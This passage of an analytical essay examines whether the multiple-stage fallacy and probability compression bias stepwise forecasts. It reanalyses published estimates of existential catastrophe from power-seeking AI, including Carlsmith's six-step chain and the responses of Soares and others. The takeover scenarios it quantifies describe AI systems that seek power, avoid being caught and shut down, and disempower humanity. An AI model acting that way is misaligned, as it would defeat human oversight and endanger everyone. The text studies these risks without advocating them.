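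The reviewer acknowledged that this was not the effect Yudkowsky had described. People judged blame for harm that had already occurred, and did not estimate or multiply any probabilities. The review also pointed out that if a short description and a detailed one lead to different answers, that doesn't show which answer is better. It left open whether the mistake lies in unpacking an event or in failing to unpack it.

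No published experiment seems to have tested the effect directly yet. The studies of spinners and marbles show how people combine steps, but they use short chains and mostly tell or teach participants the probabilities. So they can't show whether a forecaster who divides a real event into more steps gets a worse answer.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would use questions that will soon have a clear answer, such as whether a particular bill will become law by the end of the year. Researchers would randomly assign forecasters to four groups. One group would estimate the probability of the whole event directly. The other three would estimate conditional probabilities for 3, 6 or 12 steps, and a computer would multiply their answers. The longer lists would divide the same steps more finely, so that every group was judging the same event.

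If forecasters adjust properly for the length of the list, the groups should give the same average estimate. Suppose instead that every judgment is linearly compressed with a d of 0.1, that an event has a true chance of 50%, and that its steps are equally likely. The direct estimate would still be 50%, but the stepwise estimates would be about 40% with three steps, 29% with six and 15% with twelve. Such a fall would show that the number of steps affects the estimates. The outcomes would then show which group's estimates were most accurate.

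A useful fifth group would read the list of 12 steps and then make a direct estimate. If this group also gives lower answers than the first group, reading the list is enough to change the judgment. If only the groups that multiply give lower answers, the cause must be their estimates for the steps.

The researchers could separate compression from a failure to learn from earlier steps by comparing the conditional estimates with how often the steps happen. Suppose steps that forecasters rate at 85% happen 95% of the time. If the gap is as large for the first step as for the last, compression is the more likely cause. If the gap grows with each step, forecasters are probably not accounting for what the earlier successes would reveal, as with the unknown tennis player. This check requires many questions, because a later step can be scored only when all the earlier ones have happened.

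The choice of events would matter as much as the number of steps. A test that used only likely steps would favour Yudkowsky's claim, because compression lowers the estimate for each likely step and therefore their product. The questions should therefore include chains of unlikely steps as well. Each list would also have to cover every way the event could happen, since otherwise a low estimate might only mean that the list had left out a route. In a separate version, forecasters could write their own lists, and researchers could count how often they leave out a route.

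Experimenters could avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about recorded facts. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer*, used quantities from an almanac to compare direct estimates with ones built from components. However, someone who half remembers the answer may adjust the component estimates to fit it, which is harder to do with a forecast.

Recruiting more forecasters would make the differences between the groups clearer but would do little to show which group was right. That depends on the number of events. If the groups' average estimates were 50% and 40%, and the true chance was 50%, about 100 unrelated events would be needed for the gap between the estimates to be twice the standard error of the observed rate. If the estimates were 2% and 1%, and the true chance was 2%, nearly 800 would be needed.

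## Evidence from forecasters and risk surveys

Until someone runs that experiment, the nearest substitute is the record of people who forecast real events. They have more reason to be careful than a student judging marbles, because they know the outcome may prove them wrong. But most studies of forecasters were not designed to test unpacking or compression, so their results often fit several explanations.

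### Experts who spelled out possible futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over many years for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In some exercises, he asked experts to spell out several possible futures and judge how likely each was. Only one could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to more.

Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were the better forecasters overall, but the scenario exercises inflated their probability estimates more than those of hedgehogs. A likely reason is that foxes can see how almost any story might come true, while hedgehogs dismiss stories that clash with their big idea.

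Suppose a fox gives three possible futures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and thinking through each one in detail raises its probability by 10 points, bringing the total to 130%. Dividing each probability by 1.3 restores the total to 100% but leaves the three at 46%, 31% and 23%, slightly closer together than before.

These futures are alternatives joined by "or", so the exercises extend the result from the Tel Aviv physicians to political experts but don't test a chain of steps. Another of Tetlock's findings is more relevant to chains. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that after a surprising result, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their own earlier probabilities implied, and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way.

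Updating too little could make a stepwise estimate too low, as with the unknown tennis player, whose real chance of winning all six rounds is about 15%. A forecaster whose belief moves only 59% as far as it should would put her chance at 7%, and one whose belief moves 19% as far as it should would put it at 3%. Both estimates are too low even though neither forecaster is reluctant to give high probabilities. Tetlock's figures therefore support Yudkowsky's complaint about updating too little on earlier steps more than his complaint about middling probabilities.

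Collins also notes that few experts spontaneously allowed for the chance that their whole view was mistaken. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives a government a 10% chance of falling, and would put the chance at 50% if the theory were wrong. The expert should say 18%, but will say 10% if they ignore the chance that the theory is wrong. This mistake makes forecasts too extreme, so it can hide compression in the same person's answers.

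According to the investment research site CXO Advisory's summary of the book, forecasters tended to overestimate the probability of rare events, and experts did so more than dilettantes, who were educated professionals judging subjects outside their field. Compression predicts that people will overestimate rare events, but it does not explain why experts would do so more, since they have more cases to draw on. Unpacking explains that difference better, because an expert can think of more ways for a rare event to happen.

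### Pushing pooled forecasts outwards

When many people forecast the same event, their average is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, but it tends to be too cautious. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, analyse a correction known as extremizing, which pushes the pooled probability p towards 0 or 1:

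extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

An a of 1 does not change the forecast. An a of 2 turns 80% into 94% and 20% into 6%, and leaves 50% unchanged. The formula multiplies the log-odds by a, so setting a to 1/γ exactly reverses the log-odds form of compression when that compression pulls towards 50%.

Baron and colleagues show that a group's average forecast can be too cautious even when no member prefers middling probabilities. So if extremizing the average, or moving it toward 0 or 1, improves accuracy, that is not enough evidence to conclude that individual forecasters avoid extreme numbers. The forecasting website Metaculus, however, says its own pooled forecast extremizes to compensate for systematic human biases.

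Random errors can pull a group's average forecast towards 50% because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the best possible forecast, given everything anyone in the group knows, is 95%. One forecaster gets it right, another overestimates the odds by a factor of four, and a third underestimates them by the same factor. Their answers are 95%, 99% and 83%, which average 92%. The average is too low because there is more room for error below 95% than above it, but the median is still 95%.

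Taking the median does not help when the forecasters know different things. Suppose five people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 60%. Each is well calibrated, since events to which they individually give 60% happen 60% of the time. Someone who had all five pieces of evidence should say 88%, yet the average and the median are both 60%. If all five had relied on the same piece of evidence, 60% would be the right forecast for the group. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* therefore calculates the best amount of extremizing from how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

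In this example, the right answer for the group lies above every individual forecast. Satopää (2014) reasons that if each forecast were the right answer plus a random error, the best pooled forecast would usually fall within the range of the individual ones. But pooled forecasts improve when they can fall outside that range, which suggests that forecasters are interpreting different pieces of information. This is evidence against purely random error, but it does not rule out compression, which would also put all the forecasts on the same side of the right answer.

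Baron and colleagues compared the average with the median to see how much each cause mattered. Their data came from the first year of a forecasting tournament with 1,973 participants, who answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For 80 questions with two possible answers, they looked for the value of *a* that gave the lowest Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes.

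| Forecasters | Pooled by | Best a | What 80% becomes | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Average | 2.43 | 97% | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 92% | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others | Average | 3.08 | 99% | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 96% | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The medians needed less adjustment toward 0 or 1 than the averages, as expected if random errors were part of the problem, but they still needed a substantial amount. Baron and colleagues attribute this to forecasters who keep their estimates moderate because they know they are missing information, and experts would have less reason to do so.

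A habit of avoiding extreme numbers would affect the medians too, and experts might have less of that habit. If compression explained all of the experts' 1.78, γ would be about 0.56, close to the 0.6 used in the earlier log-odds example. If missing information explained all of it, there would be no compression. Baron and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether forecasters hold back by the right amount. They suggest also asking people how likely they would be to be right if they had all the available information. Someone who is cautious only because of missing information should give a higher answer to that question.

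The case for extremizing stepwise estimates depends on whether they come from one person or a group. A lone forecaster such as Carlsmith has no colleagues' evidence to pool, so the success of extremizing gives no reason to move his individual steps further from 50%. A group has to decide whether to extremize before or after multiplying the steps. If its median is 85% for each of six steps, the product is 38%. With an a of 1.78, extremizing each step before multiplying raises the estimate to 77%, while extremizing only the product lowers it to 29%.

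The formula also assumes that 50% is the natural starting point. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes the adjustment more precisely, as a push away from a prior probability. Suppose an event has a 5% chance before anyone looks at the evidence, and a group's pooled forecast is 20%. With an a of 1.5, pushing the forecast away from 50% lowers it to 11%, but pushing it away from 5% raises it to 35%. The choice of prior can therefore reverse the direction of the correction for rare events. Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were too extreme.

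### The same risk as a percentage and as "1 in X"

Forecasts of human extinction involve much smaller probabilities than most political forecasts. The largest collection comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did little to change either group's forecasts.

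The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports as its main result that the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of events with known chances. These ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through death by lightning (1 in 300,000), to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then estimated each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X".

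| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In the first survey, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. In the second, the median respondent considered it less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

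The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much either one mattered. Most everyday percentages lie between 1% and 99%, and 1 in 15 million is awkward to write as 0.0000067%. People are more used to seeing remote chances, such as lottery odds, in the "1 in X" format. But a list of examples that runs to 1 in 10 million may also suggest that the researchers expect a very large X. People were also answering for a second time and may have reconsidered.

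Some respondents may have misunderstood the "1 in X" format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is a larger risk than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. Its evidence concerns people reading probabilities, but someone writing an answer could make the same mistake and enter a huge X to express great concern.

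Separating these effects would take four randomly assigned groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X", and one group in each pair would see the examples first. The examples would have to match the format, so people answering in percentages would see the chance of death by lightning as about 0.0003%. A fifth group could use "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

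Even if the second answers were people's true beliefs, which nobody has established, the result would not show how badly people misjudge likely steps, because two formulas that fit the same survey answer give very different estimates for those steps. In the linear formula, a d of 0.05 turns a belief close to zero into 5%. It also turns 95% into 90.5%, which lowers the probability of a chain of six such steps from 74% to 55%. In the log-odds formula with a pull towards 50%, turning 1 in 15 million into 5% requires a γ of about 0.18. That would turn 95% into 63% and lower the probability of the six-step chain to 6%.

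The survey also asked only for direct estimates. A stepwise estimate can reach a very small probability without anyone writing a small percentage, since six steps at 10% each multiply to one in a million. So if the percentage format makes direct estimates of extinction too high, that could help explain why stepwise estimates are lower, even if the stepwise estimates are accurate.

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters answered the "1 in X" version of the question. Many experts already had settled views, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so the format might affect both groups less than it affected the public. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, so the percentage format did not prevent them from giving answers below 1%. Still, an effect one thousandth as large as the public's would reduce the experts' 3% to 0.005%.

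Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The institute's post about future tournaments, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, listed better methods for such forecasts as one of five research topics. In 2025, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed these methods among its forthcoming work.

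### Checking the tournament's early questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Some of the largest surprises were about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The other three AI outcomes in the table are scores on standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge of many subjects (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY).

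| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The olympiad result is poor evidence about how people handle small probabilities. Compression would have pushed the superforecasters' forecasts up, closer to the outcome. Participants also forecast the year in which AI would win gold, which is a different task from judging one event on its own.

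A single outcome is weak evidence of calibration, since events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 attempts. The gold medal was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' 8.6% forecast as under the superforecasters' 2.3%. But each event with the same two forecasts that fails to happen would slightly favour the superforecasters, and about twenty such failures would cancel the experts' advantage.

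Faster progress than expected in language models could explain the results on all four AI questions, so they are not four separate tests. The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Mistaken beliefs about each technology explain this pattern more easily than a general reluctance to give extreme answers.

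According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Overestimating unlikely events, as compression implies, could explain this result, but accurate forecasters can also lose to such a rule. If ten independent events each have a 3% chance of happening, there is a 74% chance that none will. If none does, a forecaster who gave every event 0% scores better than one who correctly gave each event 3%.

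Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the resolved questions. The educated public was much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant. This is another reason not to assume that the "1 in X" format would change the public's and the participants' estimates equally. Among participants, accuracy on the early questions barely correlated with estimates of long-term risk, so it is little help in choosing between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

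Testing small probabilities directly would take far more questions. If forecasters gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, that would be reason to suspect that 1% was too high, because if each event really had a 1% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. The same test for a forecast of 1 in 15 million would take about 45 million events.

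## How far compression could have moved stepwise estimates of AI catastrophe

There won't soon be enough outcomes to check whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are too low. But several people have published the steps behind their estimates, so anyone can apply the compression formula in reverse to see how much compression could have changed them. Three of these estimates range from 2.6% to 77%, so the same calculation can test whether compression could explain why people who have thought hard about the question disagree so widely.

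### Three chains of steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assesses one kind of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power for themselves. These systems make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, military strategy or persuasion. He estimates the probability that each of six steps happens by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

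| Step | Probability | What he bases it on |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning helps with many tasks, though specialised systems might do without it |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Controlling a system's objectives looks hard, but training and testing may remove most of the danger |
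| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, but smaller accidents should give warning |
| Almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | The world might still regain control after damage on that scale |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | A view he says he had not thought about very much |

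Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps gives about 5%. In May 2022, he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. That estimate has no end date and is not limited to the six steps, so it does not directly update the earlier figure.

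Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he assigned probabilities to a three-step version of the argument: 85% that the systems would become possible, 95% that safe ones would be much harder to build, and 95% that the unsafe ones would disempower humanity. These multiply to 77%. Most of his hope came from the chance that the technology would take longer to arrive than he expected. He suspected even 77% was a bit low, partly because he had not properly allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy.

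Carlsmith had given the same three steps 65%, 35% and 20%. Replacing only his 20% with Soares's 95% raises the product from about 5% to 22%, and also replacing his 35% with Soares's figure raises it to 59%. So most of the disagreement is about what happens once the systems exist. Soares expects an AI system with enough understanding of biology and engineering could kill everyone, for instance with self-spreading nanomachines. Carlsmith thinks there is a big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human power.

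The third estimate comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the reply *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Harms checked his own wording of the steps with the blogger, who agreed that it was accurate. The blogger had stated the chance of escape at each stage, which gives these chances of things going wrong:

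- people build AI systems capable of deciding to seize power, at any time up to the distant future (90%);
- training on human feedback fails to make most of them safe (30%);
- better methods, invented later, also fail (30%);
- nobody catches the systems misbehaving in time to shut them down and ban them (40%);
- the systems are able to defeat humanity (80%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, and together they give 2.6%. Like Carlsmith's figure, this estimate leaves out catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause, which the blogger considers more likely.

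### Carlsmith's own warning

Carlsmith anticipated the charge of bias and, citing Yudkowsky and Kaufman, listed the same three dangers that Yudkowsky raised. The danger related to compression is that his overall estimate might depend on how many premises he used, because "we might be generically reluctant to assign very high probabilities to a premise".

He did not think this was a reason to stop multiplying the probabilities of steps. With a short list or a direct estimate, it can be easy to overlook how many separate things an outcome requires. He also pointed out that a bias in one method does not make another method better. He tried shorter and reversed versions of his list but doubted that they removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

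His worry about high probabilities applies mainly to steps that are close to certain. He gave only the last step in his list a probability above 80%, and he gave two steps less than 50%. A general pull towards the middle would have made those two estimates too high.

### Applying the formula in reverse

Rearranging the linear compression formula gives the true probability that would lead to a given judgment:

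true probability = (judged probability − d) / (1 − 2d)

With a d of 0.05, a judgment of 80% corresponds to a true probability of 83%, and 40% corresponds to 39%. Carlsmith and Soares both gave an answer of 95%, which corresponds to certainty at this d. A larger d would put the true probability above 100%, so on this model a person who says 95% has a d of at most 0.05.

The table shows the three estimates with this much compression undone at every step. It also shows them with the log-odds form of compression undone, assuming a pull towards 50% and the γ of 0.6 used in earlier examples. The corrected figures are new calculations, not the forecasters' own.

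| Forecaster | Published estimate | Linear correction, d = 0.05 | Log-odds correction, γ = 0.6 | Harmonic mean of the published steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 77% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 58% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 43% |

Correcting for compression lowers Bentham's Bulldog's estimate and raises the others. This follows from the harmonic-mean rule, because only Bentham's Bulldog's steps have a harmonic mean below one half, where compression raises a product instead of lowering it. In Carlsmith's chain, undoing linear compression on the four likelier steps raises the product by 15%. Undoing it on the two 40% steps then lowers the product by about 5%, for a net rise of 9%, or half a percentage point.

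The correction is far smaller than Carlsmith's own uncertainty. He wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for every step, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%.

Correcting Bentham's Bulldog's estimate for compression lowers it, because the reductions to his two 30% steps and his 40% step outweigh the increases to the two likely ones. Harms accuses him of all three errors in Yudkowsky's charge, including the habit of giving middling probabilities. If that habit is a pull towards 50%, it made the blogger's estimate slightly too high. His three low numbers may still be wrong, but the error would have to come from a mistaken view of how well training and later safeguards will work.

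Compression would matter much more in another example from the blogger's review, in which someone gives all five stages a 90% chance of going wrong and ends up with only 59%. Undoing a d of 0.05 raises each 90% to 94% and the product to 75%. Compression of that size would therefore lower this person's estimate by 16 percentage points but raise the blogger's own by 0.2 points.

Uniform compression would have made the gap between 5% and 77% look smaller than it is, so it doesn't explain the gap. The linear correction widens the gap from 72 percentage points to 83.

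### Allowing more compression

The limit of 0.05 on d is not certain, because the compression models describe a person's average answer over many judgments, while each forecaster gave one published answer per step. In the Bayesian sampler, the limit still holds, since no single answer can be higher than 1 − d. In the noise model, a single answer can exceed 1 − d by chance. Suppose a step always succeeds, and someone with a d of 0.1 recalls ten cases of it. Her average answer will be 90%, but about 35% of the time she will misread none of the cases and answer 100%.

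Larger values of d are therefore worth trying on Carlsmith's numbers, with any step the formula would put above 100% capped at 100%.

| d at every step | Carlsmith's estimate after correction |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6% |
| 0.10 | 5.8% |
| 0.20 | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 5.8% |

The result never exceeds 6.3%. When d is above 0.2, the falls in the two 40% steps outweigh any further rise in the 65% steps. Even the strong compression in Costello and Watts's weather experiments, where d was about 0.25, would account for less than one percentage point of any error in Carlsmith's estimate.

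Compression may also differ from step to step. Carlsmith may have compressed his estimates only for the steps he found likely, and given accurate ones for the rest. As a harsher test, suppose it was certain that the systems would become possible, that there would be strong incentives to build them, and that losing power to them would be a catastrophe. The remaining three steps give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or 10.4%. This is close to his 2022 estimate of more than 10%, but he did not say in his note which steps he had changed his mind about, so the match is not evidence that compression had lowered the original figure.

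Making the trillion-dollar damage certain as well would leave only the two 40% steps, with a product of 16%. That is the highest figure a pull towards 50% could have hidden, however strong it was and however it varied between steps. If a forecaster's average answer is 40% because of such a pull, the true probability must be 40% or less. By the same reasoning, the ceiling for Bentham's Bulldog's chain is 3.6%. To get from 16% to 77%, the two remaining steps in Carlsmith's chain would need probabilities of about 88% each, and only a different view of AI safety and of humanity's ability to recover could justify that.

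These ceilings assume that the pull is towards 50%. A pull towards a much lower number, such as 10%, could cause a true 50% to be reported as 40%. Partition dependence can cause this when a question lists many possible outcomes, but each of Carlsmith's steps is a yes-or-no question.

They also don't protect against ordinary mistakes. If the two 40% answers should both have been 50%, his product would be 8%, and if both should have been 30%, it would be 2.9%. Random errors of ten points in those two steps therefore matter much more than any uniform compression. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah estimated the six steps himself without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. The Alignment Newsletter reports that he got 3%, then decided he had underestimated the chance of high-impact failures and moved to about 4%. The similar results suggest that Carlsmith's total was not a slip, though both men could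 share the same mistaken view.

### What the reviewers' numbers add

Twelve people, including Soares, reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Seven of the twelve gave at least one step a probability of at least 95% or at most 5%, so most of them were willing to use probabilities near 0% or 100%.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate. He put a 0.1% chance on safe systems being much harder to build and a 0.5% chance on humanity losing power. In the linear model, an average answer of 0.1% implies a d of no more than 0.001, so there is almost no compression to correct. His doubts are about the argument itself. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which is roughly that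 gaining power is useful to agents with very different goals. He finds that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a strong enough version.

Most reviewers' overall estimates were simply the products of their steps, so we can't tell from them how a direct estimate would have compared. Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest exception. His six answers were 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%. He was also one of the reviewers who raised concerns about the multiple-stage fallacy.

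Every step in Kokotajlo's chain is likely, so compression should distort this kind of chain most. How much it could explain depends heavily on the formula. His answer of 98% limits d in the linear model to 0.02, and undoing that much compression raises the product only to 48%. In the log-odds model, a γ of about 0.68 would raise it to 65%, because that model can strongly compress a step like his 75% and still allow an answer of 98%. Compression could therefore explain the gap between his two figures, but he may also have added the chance of disasters that do not fit the six steps, or thought that his later answers had not taken enough account of the earlier ones.

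### Learning too little from the earlier steps

The last of these possibilities is the main alternative to compression. The LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy*, from June 2023, argues that people almost always underestimate how strongly the steps in a chain are correlated. It suggests that a few general beliefs influence many of a forecaster's answers. For example, someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps may think that safety will be hard to achieve and that an AI system could take over quickly. Similarly, someone who doubts that society can resist strong incentives may expect companies to build dangerous systems and use them carelessly.

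If one of those beliefs turns out to be right, several steps become more likely at once. A forecaster who imagines that the first few steps have happened may accept them as facts but keep the general outlook that had made them seem unlikely. The forecaster's probabilities for the later steps will then be too low.

The post also says that forecasters often work out these probabilities because somebody else disagrees with them. Each step that happens is then evidence that the other person understands the subject better, even if the forecaster can't see why. The post compares this with a trader who bets against the market three days in a row and loses each time. The trader should hesitate to make a fourth such bet, even if all four concern different companies and rest on separate reasons.

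A formal result in the post supports the same idea. An idealised reasoner who sees a simple procedure produce one correct statement after another will, in the long run, come to trust its next statement, whatever probability that statement originally had. The result applies to very long series, so it does not show how far a forecaster should change their mind after three or four steps.

### Correlations between the reviewers' answers

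As an illustration, *Multiple stages of fallacy* converts the reviewers' answers to log-odds and calculates how strongly the answers to different steps were correlated. The post highlights two positive correlations. Reviewers who thought safe systems would be hard to build tended to think humanity would lose power, and those who expected strong incentives tended to expect high-impact failures.

The author advises readers to put almost no trust in the accompanying significance test. The calculation left out one anonymous reviewer and had to assign numbers to several steps that Soares had merged. The test also requires the correlations to be independent, and they are not.

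The two correlations are fragile when recalculated from the ten reviewers who gave a number for each of the first five steps. The correlation between the difficulty of safety and the loss of power is 0.91, but much of that comes from Thorstad's two tiny probabilities. Without him, it falls to 0.68, and with only nine reviewers left, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.93. The correlation between incentives and high-impact failures is 0.64 with Thorstad and 0.61 without him.

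A strong correlation between people's answers to different steps would not prove that any of them had reasoned badly. Suppose half of a group gives 90% to every step and the other half gives 30%. The answers are perfectly correlated across the group, but each person could still have calculated the overall probability correctly from their own beliefs. A forecaster who is unsure which half is right makes a mistake if, when estimating a later step, they don't treat the earlier steps having happened as evidence for the 90% half.

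The reviewers' own numbers give an idea of how large this mistake could be. Nine of them gave a probability for all six steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of the nine is equally likely to have the right picture of the world. There are two ways to combine their answers:

- averaging the nine answers to each step and multiplying the six averages, which gives 5.6%;
- multiplying each person's six answers first and averaging the nine products, which gives 11.2%.

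Given the forecaster's assumption, 11.2% is the correct figure. Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer because it keeps weighting the nine sets of estimates equally, even after some have predicted events much better than others. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the two most worried of the nine, together start with 22% of the weight. If the first four steps happen, their share should rise to 59%. The chance of the fifth step, that humanity loses power, should then be 74%, rather than the 53% given by a plain average of the nine answers.

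Failing to learn from the earlier steps halves the estimate in this example, whereas undoing a uniform d of 0.05 raises Carlsmith's estimate by less than a tenth. Leaving out Kokotajlo, the most pessimistic of the nine reviewers, changes the two figures to 4.0% and 7.1%, so the result does not depend entirely on him. But the example assumes a forecaster who makes no adjustment at all, and the nine reviewers are not a random sample of reasonable opinion. Even a doubling would only raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to about 10%, still far below Soares's estimate.

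### Whether these forecasters made the mistake

There is some evidence that Carlsmith adjusted his estimates for the earlier steps. He explains his 65% for high-impact failures by saying that the probability "goes up a lot" once he assumes strong incentives and difficult safety problems. He also writes that if AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, "things are looking dire", although he still gives humanity a 60% chance of avoiding a permanent loss of power. His reasons show that he tried to condition on the earlier steps, but not whether he adjusted his estimates enough.

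Bentham's Bulldog makes the same defense. Harms quotes him as saying that he explicitly assumed the other stages had failed, and that his case differs from Silver's estimate for Trump. A candidate who has survived three stages of a nomination contest will probably survive the rest, but the blogger sees no such momentum in AI risk. Even if people build AI agents, fail to make them safe and get no warning, he does not think human extinction is close to guaranteed. Harms replies that telling yourself you are conditioning on the earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it well. He objects in particular to the blogger's use of an "outside view" for each step, because a forecaster who has assumed several specific failures is already reasoning about a particular kind of world.

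The blogger gives a 30% chance that training on human feedback fails and a 30% chance that better methods fail too. The first failure would be evidence that AI systems are harder to make safe than he had thought. If it should raise the chance of the second failure to 50%, and the two failures together should raise the chance of missing the warning signs from 40% to 55%, his estimate would be 5.9%, more than double the original. Nobody knows whether adjustments of that size are right, but they show that modest changes to two conditional probabilities can move the estimate far more than removing a d of 0.05.

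## Whether the choice of steps pushes AI estimates down or up

Undoing compression changes the probabilities in Carlsmith's list but keeps his six steps, and a critic can object to the steps too. Carlsmith listed what must happen for AI systems to take power from humanity, but he could have listed what must happen for humanity to keep it. A perfectly consistent forecaster would get matching answers from both lists, but real forecasters may not, because each list draws their attention to different possibilities.

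### Steps to disaster and ways to avert it

Each of Carlsmith's steps to catastrophe, like each of the family's steps to moving house, is also a point where the process can stop. His list reminds readers that the technology might not arrive by 2070, for example, or that the world might regain control after a costly accident. Because the list unpacks the alternative to catastrophe, it should make catastrophe seem less likely to someone who reads it and then judges the whole event.

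Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his steps, and support theory makes no general prediction about the product. To show that his list of steps lowers a stepwise estimate, a critic has to explain why the list would lead people to assign the wrong probability to a step.

Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, offers the explanation that the list leads readers to ask how humanity avoids a catastrophe, when he thinks they should ask how it reaches lasting safety. He compares this with a strategy board game, where players look for positions from which they feel confident of winning. For AI, such a position might be one where the major developers have agreed to slow down, trustworthy weaker systems watch for dangerous ones, and researchers have time to make stronger systems safe.

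Lifland worries that readers of Carlsmith's list will picture a particular AI system, or group of systems, and ask whether it would overpower humanity. Lasting safety requires that no developer anywhere releases a system that would. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing one. A reader who pictures a single developer will estimate 5%, but if the developers fail independently, the chance that at least one releases such a system is 64%. The number of developers matters less if their failures would share a cause. If they all rely on one safety method that works either for everyone or for nobody, the chance is still 5%.

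Lifland adds that some steps may deserve very high probabilities for this reason, and that people resist assigning such numbers because doing so feels overconfident. His objection therefore includes compression, but only on steps that are in fact very likely.

Carlsmith replied that a full account of how the future goes well would be too broad for his report, because it would have to cover people misusing safe AI, mediocre outcomes, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state in which nobody releases such systems, and said the report could perhaps make this clearer.

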